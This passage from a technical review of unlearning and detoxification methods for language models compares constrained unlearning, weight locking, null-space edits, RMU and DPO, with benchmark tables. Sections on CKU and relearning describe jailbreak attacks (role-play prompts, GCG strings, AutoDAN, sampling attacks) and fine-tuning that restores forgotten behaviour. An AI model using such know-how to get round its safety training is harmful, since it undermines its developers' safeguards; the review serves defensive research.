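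PDU's results were weaker on MUSE, a benchmark built from BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. On the news articles, PDU cut Llama 2 7B's overlap with the material to be forgotten from 0.61 to 0.29, close to the retrained model's 0.25. But the model's score on questions about the articles it should have retained fell from 0.56 to 0.40, the lowest of any method tested. The limit on the loss therefore didn't prevent a large drop in the ability to answer questions. With Llama 2 13B, a plain weighted sum with gradient ascent was slightly better than PDU at both forgetting and retaining.

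Other researchers also found weaknesses in PDU, though each team was promoting a rival method and may have tuned PDU less carefully than its own. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues confirmed that PDU did well on TOFU and found it the best of eight methods on MUSE News. But when they made the news forget set four times larger, PDU's combined score for forgetting and retaining fell to 0.005 out of 1. After a second unlearning request on the same model, the score fell from 0.58 to 0.02.

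In *SAUL*, Choi, Yang and Park (2026) tested a 1-billion-weight Llama on a smaller TOFU forget set of 40 questions. PDU reduced the share it answered correctly from 83% to 8%. When they reworded the questions, it answered 37% correctly, compared with 50% for the unedited model, so much of the apparent forgetting depended on the exact wording.

### Giving forgetting priority

A limit on retain loss means that the model forgets only as much as its ability budget allows. Reisizadeh and colleagues think this is the wrong way round for private or dangerous material, where incomplete removal is unacceptable. BLUR first looks for all the models that minimise the forget loss, and then chooses the one among them with the lowest retain loss:

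minimise L_retain over the set of θ that minimise L_forget

They illustrate this with a single number θ. The forget loss |θ − 1| + |θ + 1| is lowest for every θ from −1 to 1, and the retain loss (θ − 2)² is lowest at θ = 2. The two-level answer is θ = 1, the point closest to 2 among those that minimize the forget loss. A weighted sum with a weight of 0.5 on the forget loss gives θ = 1.5, which is outside that range. But any weight of 1 or more gives θ = 1, so the example mostly shows how hard it is to choose the weight.

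Finding every minimum of a language model's forget loss is impossible, so BLUR approximates the idea one step at a time. It removes the part of the retain gradient that lies along the forget gradient, then adds the remainder to the forget gradient multiplied by a positive constant γ. Repairing ability then can't slow forgetting, at least for small steps. Reisizadeh and colleagues prove that, for reasonably smooth losses and a suitable step size, the forget gradient shrinks towards zero on average, so training settles down, but not necessarily at the lowest possible forget loss.

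BLUR can use different forget losses, and the choice strongly affects how much ability the model loses. In a test on hazardous knowledge with Zephyr-7B, a chat model, one version lowered accuracy on biology and cybersecurity questions to about 27%, close to guessing, while MMLU fell only from 58.1% to 57.0%. Another version, whose loss makes the forget texts less likely than under the original model, forgot about as much but lowered MMLU to 48.4%.

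Prioritizing forgetting does not protect the model if training goes wrong. When Toufikuzzaman and colleagues ran BLUR on TOFU's 10% forget set, average utility over five runs was only 0.09, compared with 0.55 in the original paper. The priority also did not ensure that the model forgot. In Choi and colleagues' test on 40 questions, the model still answered 36% correctly after BLUR and 49% when the questions were reworded, about the same as before unlearning.

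Choi and colleagues propose a third arrangement, which minimises the retain loss while requiring the forget loss to reach a chosen level. Once the model has forgotten enough, the constraint's multiplier falls to zero and forgetting stops. A company that must keep its product working would limit lost ability instead. If its firm requirement is a toxicity target, it would constrain the forget loss and accept the resulting loss of ability. It would still have to check generated text against the target, because the forget loss doesn't measure how often the model produces toxic output.

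### Why flat outputs suit facts better than abuse

TOFU, MUSE and the hazardous-knowledge test concern facts and texts. None of the experiments so far in this section measured toxic output, and there is a good reason to doubt that PDU's forget loss would work for suppressing it.

A model that has unlearned a private address should be uncertain about it. After a toxic prompt, however, a user wants a civil continuation, which requires the model to be confident about ordinary words, and most words in most insults are ordinary. In the half-sentence about the woman who is "full", for example, both the toxic continuation and the harmless one about water begin with "of". Flattening the toxic continuation trains the model to consider "of" no more likely than any other token in its vocabulary.

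A model that followed this training perfectly would produce random tokens after toxic prompts. A toxicity classifier would probably give them a low score, so the edit would look successful. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues saw a milder version of this with their own forget loss, which stops training on a token once the model's uncertainty about it reaches 70% of the maximum. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, that equals the uncertainty of choosing among about 3,800 equally likely tokens. Their models sometimes answered forgotten questions with strings that were not language. They argue that obvious nonsense is safer than a plausible wrong answer about private data, and that a developer can replace it with "I don't know". This argument is reasonable for a question about someone's medical history but much less so for a story in which one character insults another.

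The limit on retain loss could help if the retain set contained civil continuations of the same toxic prompts. But the two losses would then push the probabilities of the same words in opposite directions, and the model could forget little without exceeding the limit. Changing the forget loss would be better, and the constrained method allows it. A developer could apply the forget loss only to the abusive words, or train the model to prefer a civil continuation to the toxic one.

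### Gradient surgery on a toxic GPT-2

Zheng and Wang, in *Detoxification via Gradient Surgery*, a study also known as ToxiGS, tested something close to the second option. They started from a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on about 250,000 examples from ToxiGen and compared two ways of making it less toxic. GradDiff is a weighted sum that uses gradient ascent on toxic continuations. The other, idkDPO, trains the model to prefer a safe reply, in the style of "I don't know", to the toxic continuation. Its loss depends on

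Δ = log [p(safe) / p₀(safe)] − log [p(toxic) / p₀(toxic)]

where p₀ is the probability under the starting model. Raising Δ lowers the loss, but by less and less, so the push fades once the model clearly prefers the safe reply. Both methods also train on a retain set of non-toxic examples.

They ran each method with and without gradient surgery, a technique called PCGrad. If the forget gradient g_f and the retain gradient g_r point in conflicting directions, meaning that their dot product is negative, PCGrad removes from each the part that lies along the other:

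g_f′ = g_f − (g_f · g_r / |g_r|²) g_r

and likewise for g_r′. The weights then move against the sum of the two.

*Efficient Utility-Preserving Machine Unlearning with Implicit Gradient Surgery* (2025), which is related to both BLUR and the constrained form, limits the damage to retained abilities at every step. It shows that this is equivalent to one-sided surgery, which changes only the forget gradient. An example with two weights, where the forget gradient is g_f = (4, 0) and the retain gradient is g_r = (−1, 1), shows how the methods differ. The last two columns give how much each loss falls after a very small step, in units of the learning rate.

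| Method | Gradient used | Fall in forget loss | Fall in retain loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, λ = 1 | (3, 1) | 12 | −2 (it rises) |
| BLUR, γ = 1 | (4, 1) | 16 | −3 (it rises) |
| One-sided surgery, no damage allowed | (2, 2) | 8 | 0 |
| PCGrad | (2, 3) | 8 | 1 |

BLUR forgets fastest and does the most damage. One-sided surgery and PCGrad forget half as fast but don't raise the retain loss.

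Zheng and Wang scored the generated text with a Detoxify classifier and measured perplexity on WikiText:

| GPT-2 | Average toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.228 | 242 |
| GradDiff | 0.133 | 13,248 |
| GradDiff with PCGrad | 0.068 | 10,315 |
| idkDPO | 0.116 | 120 |
| idkDPO with PCGrad | 0.092 | 118 |

GradDiff with PCGrad has the lowest toxicity score, but its perplexity is above 10,000, which makes the model useless. Gradient ascent raised the loss on the toxic training texts from 3.7 per token to 61, while guessing uniformly among GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens would give about 10.8. The model had learned to give the tokens in those texts almost zero probability, so an outsider could easily work out which texts were in the forget set.

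Training the model towards a safe reply worked much better. It halved toxicity on its own, and gradient surgery cut the remaining toxicity by about a fifth. The choice of forget loss therefore mattered far more to whether the model remained usable than how the gradients were combined. The study reports no estimate of how much results vary between training runs, so the smaller gain from gradient surgery is uncertain.

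Perplexity on Wikipedia text fell from 242 to 120, but the starting model was poor at predicting this text, probably because of its fine-tuning on ToxiGen. The retain training may have repaired some of that damage, so the fall doesn't show that detoxification improves a model. The ToxiGen fine-tuning also included toxic examples, so some of the toxicity was recent and may have been easier to suppress than toxicity from the original training. Zheng and Wang did not test for over-refusal. Many ToxiGen prompts mention minority groups, so a model could lower its toxicity score by answering "I don't know" whenever such a group comes up.

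### What the limit covers

If a final check shows that the loss on the whole retain set is at or below ε, the model's average loss on those texts has risen by no more than the chosen amount. A fixed weight does not guarantee this limit, but the limit applies only to average loss on the retain set.

An average can hide a large increase in loss on a small part of the retain set. Suppose 5% of the set is in African American English and every text starts with a loss of 2.00. If the loss on the other 95% doesn't change, the loss on the African American English texts can double to 4.00 and the average will be 2.10, which is within the limit. Perplexity on those texts would rise from 7.4 to 55. This is a realistic danger when unlearning toxicity, because a biased classifier may have put harmless texts in the same dialect into the forget set.

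One remedy is to give each group its own limit ε_i and its own multiplier λ_i:

𝓛 = L_forget + Σ λ_i · (L_i − ε_i)

Separate groups could cover angry but civil comments, writing by and about minorities, and posts that quote slurs to object to them. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) takes a related approach, splitting the retained data into a part closely related to the forget set and a less related remainder. In the first stage of training, it holds the loss on the remainder at its original value and handles the closely related part separately. According to Toufikuzzaman and colleagues, its experiments covered only image models.

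The limit does not protect abilities outside the retain set. Zheng and Wang trained a GPT-2 model with GradDiff and PCGrad, and its loss on comparison texts outside the forget set rose only from 3.62 to 3.75. If those texts had been the retain set, the model would have stayed within a limit with α = 0.05, yet its perplexity on WikiText was 43 times higher than before. A retain set for detoxification therefore needs general prose and question answering as well as clean comments, and the developer still has to test knowledge and over-refusal separately.

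The limit also does not guarantee that the forgotten behaviour will stay away, since it applies only to what the model keeps. Entesari and colleagues did not test relearning or jailbreaks. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues trained small Llama models on the TOFU forget set for one more pass after unlearning. The combined score for forgetting and utility fell by an average of 61% for PDU and 69% for their own method. That pass taught the models the forgotten answers directly, and the researchers report no comparison with a model that had never seen them, so some of the fall may be new learning rather than recovery. The result still shows that a model can meet its retain limit and lose most of its measured forgetting after brief training. Developers could instead restrict which weights or internal states the training may change.

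## Constrained unlearning that limits which parts of the model change

A limit on the retain loss still allows every weight to change. Developers can instead restrict the edit by locking some weights, allowing changes only in certain directions, or training only a few layers. They hope this will preserve abilities missing from the retain set, because the edit won't change the parts of the model those abilities depend on.

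### Locking the weights behind useful answers

Constrained Knowledge Unlearning (CKU) locks the weights that matter most for ordinary answers and uses the others to unlearn harmful ones. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment via Constrained Knowledge Unlearning*, proposed it as a defence against jailbreaks. It edits some of the MLP layers, which process each token's internal state separately:

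1. Run the model on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions with answers. Give each weight w the score |w × g|, where g is the gradient of the loss on the correct answer with respect to that weight, and average the scores over the dataset. (The paper calls the scored weights "neurons".)
2. In each layer to be edited, lock the 80% of weights with the highest scores by setting their gradients to zero.
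3. Train the unlocked weights to make harmful answers less likely, using 520 harmful requests from a set called AdvBench. Stop once the answers are unlikely enough.

The score comes from research on pruning, which shrinks networks by removing weights. Setting a weight w to zero changes the loss by about −w × g, where g is the gradient, so |w × g| estimates the size of that change. But unlearning adjusts weights instead of removing them, and for small adjustments of the same size, the effect on the loss depends only on g. A weight of 2 with a gradient of 0.05 scores 0.1, while a weight of 0.01 with a gradient of 2 scores 0.02 and is more likely to stay unlocked. Yet moving each weight by 0.1 changes the loss by about 0.005 for the first and 0.2 for the second. The method may therefore leave unlocked some weights that strongly affect the loss.

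The stopping rule avoids the runaway training that ruined models in earlier gradient-ascent experiments. The loss is max(0, λ + F), where F is the log-probability of the harmful answers and λ is 1.5, so training has no effect once F falls to −1.5. If F is an average per token, as the reported settings suggest, training stops when perplexity on the harmful answers reaches about 4.5, a modest target that leaves those answers far from impossible.

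Li and colleagues tested CKU on two chat models that already had safety training. The first three attacks in the table use new requests on topics similar to those in AdvBench. AIM is a role-play prompt, GCG adds machine-optimised strings to the request, and AutoDAN evolves jailbreak prompts with a genetic algorithm. The fourth attack varies the sampling settings and leaves out the system prompt, the instructions that normally come before a user's message.

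| | Llama 2 7B Chat, before | After CKU | Llama 3 8B Instruct, before | After CKU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM success | 10.8% | 0.5% | 9.8% | 0.2% |
| GCG success | 4.1% | 1.7% | 3.6% | 1.2% |
| AutoDAN success | 27.1% | 12.7% | 24.5% | 9.8% |
| Sampling attack success | 92% | 71% | 91% | 69% |
| Average accuracy on five ability tests | 57.5% | 57.5% | 61.2% | 61.2% |

CKU barely lowered scores on the ability tests, but the strongest attack still worked about 70% of the time. Against the GCG attack, a rival defence, RSFT, which fine-tunes the model against generated attacks, did slightly better, holding the attack's success rate to 1.0% on both models. Li and colleagues chose the share of locked weights by its effect on GCG, which favours CKU in that comparison.

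These figures count an attack as successful if the reply contained none of a list of refusal phrases, so they do not measure toxic output. A nonsensical reply would count as a success, but an apology followed by harmful advice would not.

Scoring the weights also made only a small difference. When Li and colleagues chose the locked weights at random in Llama 2, GCG attacks succeeded 2.2% of the time, compared with 1.2% when they chose them by score in the same test. Average accuracy was 57.4% with random locking and 57.9% with scoring. They describe the loss of ability from random locking as considerable, but accuracy was only 0.1 points below the unedited model's. Much of CKU's protection may come from training few weights and stopping early, regardless of which weights it locks.

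### The smallest change that avoids forbidden concepts

*Machine Unlearning Meets Adversarial Robustness via Constrained Interventions on LLMs* (Rezkellah and Dakhmouche, 2025) limits the size of the edit instead of choosing weights to lock. It compares three optimisation problems, in which δ is the change to the weights and |δ| is its length.

"Towards safer regions" keeps |δ| below a limit and maximises the probability of refusal phrases such as "I cannot" after a jailbreak prompt. "Away from risky regions" uses the same limit but minimises the probability of harmful words under the worst prompt an attacker could find, which requires solving one optimisation problem inside another.

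The "point-wise" version turns the problem around. It has no budget, and looks for the smallest edit that keeps a layer's output away from every forbidden concept:

minimise |δ|² subject to |o(x) − cᵢ| ≥ ε for every i

Here o(x) is the layer's output for a jailbreak prompt x, and each cᵢ is the list of numbers that represents a forbidden concept. With one concept c, the solution is a short formula. Let h be the input to the layer, W its weights, and r = Wh − c the gap between the output and the concept. If the gap is shorter than ε, then

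δ = (ε − |r|) / |h|² × (r / |r|) hᵀ

The edited layer's output is Wh + δh, which lies exactly ε away from c. If the original output was 1 unit from the concept and ε is 3, the edit pushes the output 2 units directly away from the concept. With several concepts, the algorithm repeatedly corrects the worst violation.

The point-wise version worked best. Rezkellah and Dakhmouche report that the other two barely improved on having no defence, though the results table they cite does not include them. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the point-wise edit lowered attack success from 11% to 0% in Llama 3.1 8B, from 30% to 6% in Mistral 7B and from 22% to 2.5% in Gemma 2B. On their own harder, word-based test, attacks on the edited Mistral still succeeded 36% of the time, down from 90%.

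The results on forbidden words were weaker. The stated aim was to make a set of words unreachable, but perplexity on the forbidden text rose only from 8.6 to 13.7 in the best case (Mistral) and from 16.8 to 18.2 in the worst (Gemma). The average probability per token therefore fell by 8% to 37%, so the models could still easily produce the words.

The word list is also a poor guide to toxicity. It has about a hundred entries, including "war", "justice", "sentence" and "knife", but no slurs or swearwords. A model that avoided these words would be bad at discussing news or law, and the study does not test general ability. The results may also come from edits fitted to the same attacks used to test them, since the constraint applies to a particular prompt and the paper gives running times per test case.

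A small edit can still affect unrelated text. For another input h′, the edit shifts the layer's output in proportion to the dot product h · h′, so the output stays the same only if h′ is perpendicular to h.

### Null-space constraints

An edit can protect retained abilities if every change to a layer is at right angles to the inputs the layer receives on retained tasks. The layer's outputs on those tasks then stay exactly the same.

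Suppose a layer has two weights, (3, 1), and outputs the dot product of the weights and the input. All retained inputs lie along the direction (1, 1), such as (2, 2), and the input to unlearn is (3, 1). The developer wants to lower the output on that input from 10 to 6.

| | Weights | Output on retained input (2, 2) | Output on forget input (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | (3, 1) | 8 | 10 |
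| Smallest edit | (1.8, 0.6) | 4.8 | 6 |
| Edit at right angles to (1, 1) | (1, 3) | 8 | 6 |

The smallest edit reduces the output to 6 but also damages the retained task. The second edit adds (−2, 2) to the weights. Its dot product with (2, 2) is zero, so the retained output doesn't change. The directions in which a developer can edit the weights without changing the output on retained inputs form a null space. Here it contains only multiples of (1, −1).

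The protection has two drawbacks. The edit has to be more than twice as long to achieve the same effect, and it can't change the output for a forget input that lies in the protected direction, such as (3, 3).

In a real model, retained inputs usually have some component in every direction, so an exact null space rarely exists. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a threshold γ. The method adds up the squared components of all the retained states along each of a set of perpendicular directions, and allows edits only in directions where the total is below γ. The overall change to the retained states is then at most √γ times the size of the edit. For example, with γ = 0.01 and an edit of size 2, the change is at most 0.2. Lowering γ protects the retained states more but leaves fewer directions for unlearning.

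Ju, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning*, apply the idea to low-rank adapters. They collect internal states from retain examples and find the main directions, up to 128 per matrix, that account for 90% of the measured strength. If the columns of U are these directions, then

P⊥ = I − UUᵀ

removes the protected part of any input. Their adapter changes a weight matrix by BAP⊥ instead of BA (times a constant), so it receives only the unprotected part. Training then combines three losses, which make a prepared safe reply more likely, make the old answer less likely, and preserve answers on the retain set.

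They tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, removing one component at a time. The forget set was 5% of the invented authors in TOFU. In the table, "old answer recovered" is the share of the unwanted answer that the model can complete exactly. "Retained answers" measures overlap with the correct answers about other authors, and "utility" also covers real-world questions.

| | Old answer recovered | Retained answers | Utility |
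|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| Full method | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| Without null-space projection | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Without retain loss | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Without loss on the old answer | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.63 |

The projection helped, but the retain loss mattered far more. Without that loss, utility fell to zero even with the projection. One likely reason is that the projection protects only 128 directions, while internal states in Llama 3.1 8B have 4,096 dimensions, which leaves 97% of them unprotected. Ju and colleagues also took only one token position from each retain example, so directions that matter at other positions may have been unprotected.

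In the last row, training on the safe reply alone taught the model to give that reply, but most of the old answer remained recoverable. This matters for attempts to replace insults with polite replies.

The method also worked on hazardous knowledge. In Zephyr-7B, accuracy on dangerous biology questions fell from 64% to 27%, close to guessing, while MMLU accuracy fell only from 57.7% to 56.5%. Ju and colleagues did not test toxicity, which is probably harder. If abusive comments and angry but civil ones produce similar internal states, a constraint that protects the civil comments also blocks much of the edit.

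### Scrambling internal states with RMU

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) trains only a few layers and sets a target for the internal states instead of the output. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) describes it as one of the most widely used unlearning methods. Before training, the developer draws a random direction u of length 1 and chooses a scale c. At one chosen layer, the two losses are

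L_forget = average of |h − c·u|² over tokens in the forget set

L_retain = average of |h − h₀|² over tokens in the retain set

where h is the edited model's internal state and h₀ is the original model's. Training minimises L_forget + αL_retain. It pushes the states for all forget texts towards the same meaningless point while holding the states for retain texts in place.

The method comes from *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which also introduced a widely used test of hazardous knowledge. Instead of a random direction, an early version used the model's state after "You are a novice at" a dangerous subject minus its state after "You are an expert at" the same subject. This version updated only the chosen layer and the two before it. In Zephyr-7B, it lowered accuracy from 65.5% to 29.3% on dangerous biology questions and from 58.5% to 57.0% on MMLU.

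RMU's results depend heavily on its settings. When Ju and colleagues ran it on the same model as a comparison, MMLU accuracy fell to 23%, no better than guessing.

Dang, Pham and colleagues explain the forgetting mathematically in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*. Moving the hidden states to a random point makes the model less confident about its next token, so it gives wrong or nonsensical answers. Like flattening the model's outputs, this is better suited to removing dangerous facts than to suppressing abusive language.

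The scrambling can also affect harmless requests. *Improving the Robustness of Representation Misdirection for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025) reports that a single token from the forget set can make an edited model misbehave when it appears in a harmless question. If the forget set consisted of abusive comments, a moderator who asked what a slur meant might get nonsense back.

### A toxicity objective across nine layers

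Atil and colleagues first tried to reduce toxicity with an objective of this kind, which they had adapted for dangerous knowledge. Toxicity fell by only 2–3%. They then designed a separate objective for toxicity, which lowered it by 6–24%, depending on the model. (These appear to be percentage points, because a relative cut of 24% would be too small to explain the best model's S-unlearning score.)

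The new objective uses probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal states. For each of several layers, Atil and colleagues trained a probe to tell toxic from non-toxic text using the original model's state at the last token. The probe's weight vector, v, is that layer's toxicity direction. In Llama 3.1 8B, the cosine similarity between different layers' directions was mostly below 0.5, where 1 means the same direction, so a single direction would miss much of the toxicity signal.

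They chose three early, three middle and three late layers, and trained the model to minimise

L_forget = Σ (hᵢ · vᵢ)², summed over the nine layers

where hᵢ is the state at layer i for the last token of a toxic text. The loss is zero when the state is at right angles to the toxicity direction in every chosen layer. With a two-dimensional state and v = (1, 0), the state (3, 4) has a loss of 9 and the state (0, 4) has a loss of 0. The state (−3, 4) also has a loss of 9, so training can't lower the loss by pushing far past zero to the other side.

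At zero, the original probe can no longer use that direction to detect that the text is toxic. The loss doesn't require the model to write civil text, and the model can still represent toxicity in a direction the probe never learned.

The toxic training texts came from ParaDetox, which pairs toxic sentences with polite rewrites, but the objective did not use the rewrites. The retain loss kept the direction of each internal state on Wikipedia text close to the original but let its length change. Because Wikipedia is written formally, this loss does little to directly preserve the model's behavior on the informal writing most similar to abuse.

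During training, a reinforcement-learning rule adjusted α, the weight on the retain loss, favouring values that lowered the total loss. The total loss is a questionable guide to retained ability, because lowering α reduces it whenever the retain loss is above zero. The final values of α ranged from 0.41 for Olmo to 78 for Mistral. The method sets no fixed limit on how much ability the model can lose, so the constraint is the choice of layers and directions to target.

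The table gives S-unlearning, the combined score for low toxicity and retained MMLU accuracy:

| | Unedited | RMU | Nine-layer objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

Only Llama's combined score improved much. Mistral had one of the two largest falls in toxicity, but its combined score rose by only 0.02, so lost knowledge must have cancelled most of the benefit. In all four cases, RMU scored no better than the unmodified model.

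The training curves help explain the uneven results. In Qwen, the loss in some late layers rose above 80, so the states there ended up far from perpendicular to the toxicity direction. Late layers in Olmo also moved away from perpendicular. The best choice of layers probably differs between models, but Atil and colleagues compared choices only on Llama.

In that comparison, editing one or two layers usually left toxicity near its original level. Editing three or more reduced it further on average, especially when the group included middle and late layers, though results varied widely among groups of the same size. The study did not test whether further training would bring the toxicity back.

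### Other routes to the same output

The main risk of a narrow edit is that the model can produce the same text in another way, as the failure of one- and two-layer edits illustrates. *Projecting Out the Malice* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) shows this more directly. An MLP layer's output is a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by a number that depends on the input. Some vectors clearly promote swearwords. Duan and colleagues removed the 500 most toxic vectors, but the average toxicity score fell by only 0.08 in GPT-2 Medium and 0.04 in Qwen3-0.6B.

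One reason is that the multipliers can be negative. Suppose the first coordinate stands for toxicity. The vector (−1, 0.5) looks harmless, but multiplied by −2 it becomes (2, −1), which makes the output more toxic. A developer who removes only vectors that point in the toxic direction will leave this one in place.

GLOSS removes directions instead of individual vectors. It compares the model's internal states on 500 pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences, keeps the directions most strongly associated with a list of bad words, and combines them into one toxic subspace. It then removes that subspace from the output weights of the MLP layers, so no combination of those layers' vectors can have a component in it.

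| | Toxicity before | After GLOSS | Perplexity before | After GLOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.45 | 0.25 | 10.6 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.47 | 0.21 | 9.7 | 10.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.43 | 0.25 | 9.7 | 11.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.42 | 0.23 | 15.8 | 17.4 |

Removing random subspaces of the same size hardly changed toxicity, so the choice of directions mattered. GLOSS's wider edit was far more effective than removing vectors, but it raised perplexity and still left about half of the toxicity score. GLOSS doesn't edit the attention layers, which also add to the internal states. The bad-word list may miss directions that carry polite contempt.

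A narrow edit can work very well when a developer knows exactly where to make it. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo models on the personal details of invented people and confined each group's details to a known, random 5% of the eligible weights. They could then check whether unlearning methods changed the weights that stored those details. For email addresses in the 1-billion-weight model, the best ordinary method located those weights barely better than chance, scoring 0.515 on a scale where 0.5 is random and 1 is perfect.

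They also tested simple gradient-based unlearning that could change only the correct weights. It made the models forget the addresses, left other abilities largely intact, and was the hardest to reverse by fine-tuning on other people's details. With AlphaEdit and MemFlex, which estimate which parts of the model to change, the models leaked many of the addresses again. They leaked fewer with SimNPO, which can change any weight, but lost more general ability. Results for other kinds of personal data were less consistent.

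AlphaEdit also uses a null-space constraint, and Boglioni and colleagues found that it could not separate details with a similar structure. Stronger settings reduced memory of the forget set and the retain set almost equally. The same could easily happen with abusive comments and civil ones from the same website.

No one has a comparable map of where toxicity lies in an ordinary model, and the experiments by Duan and Atil suggest that toxicity is spread across many vectors and layers. A developer should therefore start with an edit that covers several middle and late layers, then narrow it only if toxic output stays low on kinds of abuse that were not used to choose the weights or directions.

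## Why toxic ability can remain in the weights

An edit can make toxic output rare and still leave the parts of the model that produce it in working order. A single neuron in an MLP layer shows how. It adds m · v to the internal state h, where v is its fixed output vector and its trigger k sets the multiplier:

m = max(0, k · h)

Suppose v makes insults more likely, k is (1, 0), and a toxic prompt produces the state h = (2, 1). Then m = 2, and the layer adds 2v. Training can prevent the insult by shrinking v to zero, or by changing earlier layers so that the same prompt produces h = (0, 1), which makes m zero. The output is the same either way. The second change only bypasses the neuron, so anything that moves h back towards (2, 1) will activate it again.

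The bypass can require a smaller change to the weights than erasing v. Suppose 1,000 weights in earlier layers affect the first coordinate of h, and changing any one of them by 1 moves that coordinate by 1. To move it by 2, each weight has to change by only 0.002, and the squares of these changes add up to 0.004. Erasing a v of length 1 gives a sum of squares of 1. A training method that penalises distance from the original model will therefore tend to spread tiny changes over many weights, provided they do little harm on other prompts.

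A bypass also stops further training from changing v. The gradient for v is proportional to m, so it is zero once m is zero on the training prompts.

With many losses, including idkDPO's, the gradient on all the weights also shrinks during training. idkDPO adapts direct preference optimisation (DPO), whose loss is −log σ(βΔ), where Δ is the model's shift in preference from the toxic continuation to the clean one, β is a constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The gradient with respect to Δ is proportional to σ(−βΔ), which falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.007 once βΔ reaches 5. The weights then hardly change, even if the model could still produce abuse on other prompts.

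### What this implies for the two methods

A subtracted task vector is a fixed shift in the weights that can only reverse what fine-tuning changed. A model that can already write insults may not need to learn much to become more toxic. Toxic fine-tuning could make the existing neuron easier to trigger, for example by changing k from (1, 0) to (1.5, 0) and leaving v alone. If the clean copy's k stays at (1, 0), the contrastive vector is (0.5, 0) for k and zero for v. Subtracting it at full strength lowers k from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0), which halves the multiplier on the toxic prompt from 2 to 1 but leaves the output vector v unchanged.

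This is an inference, because Ilharco, Gao and their colleagues measured toxic output and fluency after subtraction, which cannot show whether the edit worked this way. But if toxic fine-tuning strengthens v itself, subtraction will weaken v too, and a large λ keeps moving the weights after toxic output has become rare. Still, the edited weights are never further from the original toxic model than the length of λc. A short distance doesn't guarantee that later training will quickly return the weights to that model, but it makes this more plausible.

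Constrained unlearning gives a more direct reason to expect some toxic ability to remain. Limiting how much general ability the model can lose favours small changes to the weights, because large ones are more likely to exceed the limit. If the method also freezes some weights, any toxic ability stored in them remains. This too is an inference about toxicity, since the main tests of these methods concerned facts or measured only the output.

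### Preference training in GPT-2 and Llama 2

The claim that toxic ability survives training comes largely from *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, which studied DPO. Like constrained methods, DPO pushes the model to stay close to the original, but it differs from both constrained unlearning and task-vector subtraction.

The researchers first looked for the neurons that promote abuse in GPT-2 Medium. They trained a linear probe on the model's last-layer states to separate toxic from non-toxic comments, and it was right 94% of the time. They then picked the 128 neurons whose output vectors aligned most closely with the probe's direction. Computing which tokens a vector makes more likely shows what it does. One vector promoted common swearwords, while another promoted words such as "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant".

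Next, they subtracted some of these directions from the last-layer state while the model was writing. This left the weights alone. They chose the strength of each subtraction so that perplexity roughly matched that of the DPO model:

| GPT-2 Medium | Average toxicity on challenging prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.453 | 21.7 |
| Probe direction subtracted | 0.245 | 23.6 |
| One toxic neuron's vector subtracted | 0.305 | 23.3 |
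| Main direction shared by the toxic vectors subtracted | 0.268 | 23.5 |
| After DPO | 0.208 | 23.3 |

These results confirm that the directions affect toxic output, but the test shows less than it appears to. The model converts the last-layer state into token probabilities, and the probe direction points towards swearwords, so subtracting it from that state works partly like a soft word filter.

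For the DPO training, the researchers built 24,576 pairs of continuations to Wikipedia sentences, each pair containing one ordinary and one toxic continuation. Training converged after about 6,700 pairs. It changed the model's behaviour but barely changed its weights. Every set of weights, including the toxic vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original. When the trained model was given the half-sentence about the woman who is "full of", its most likely next word was "it", but the swearword that had ranked first before training still ranked third.

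The toxic neurons responded less strongly to prompts that used to elicit abuse, because the internal states reaching them had moved in a consistent direction, out of the region that triggers them. This shift came from tiny changes to many output vectors in earlier layers. Most of those vectors had moved in the opposite direction to the shift, but they still contributed to it because GPT-2's inactive neurons have multipliers slightly below zero. A negative multiplier reverses the sign of a change to the vector when the layer adds it to the state.

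Llama 2 7B has a different kind of MLP layer, in which a gate helps set each neuron's multiplier. DPO reduced its toxicity from 0.359 to 0.138 by turning down the toxic neurons, both at the gate and in the term the gate multiplies. The researchers found no comparable shift from earlier layers.

They then strengthened the response of a few toxic neurons without retraining. GPT-2's toxicity returned to its original level, while Llama 2 regained between a third and a half of the toxicity it had lost. This is stronger evidence that the toxic ability survived than the similarity of the weights is. The evidence is much stronger for GPT-2 than for Llama 2, where something else must have kept toxicity down.

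One weakness is that the same probe identified the toxic neurons and guided the generation of the toxic training examples. The DPO model may therefore have learned to avoid the kind of abuse the probe detects best, which would make those neurons look more important than they are.

### Most of the effect lies outside the toxic neurons

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, found that changes in the toxic neurons explain only a small part of DPO's effect on toxicity. They copied the average multipliers of the 256 most toxic neurons after DPO into the original model. This reproduced 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity in GPT-2 Medium, 17% in Mistral 7B, 3% in Llama 3.1 8B and 2.5% in Gemma 2 2B.

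The rest came from small shifts across all the MLP neurons. After DPO, a little over half of them pushed the state less towards toxicity and the others pushed it more, leaving a small net reduction in each layer. Much of the improvement came from neurons that point away from toxicity and had become more active. When Yang and colleagues copied the new multipliers of every neuron that now pushed less towards toxicity, toxicity fell further than under DPO in GPT-2 and Mistral, and nearly as far in Llama and Gemma.

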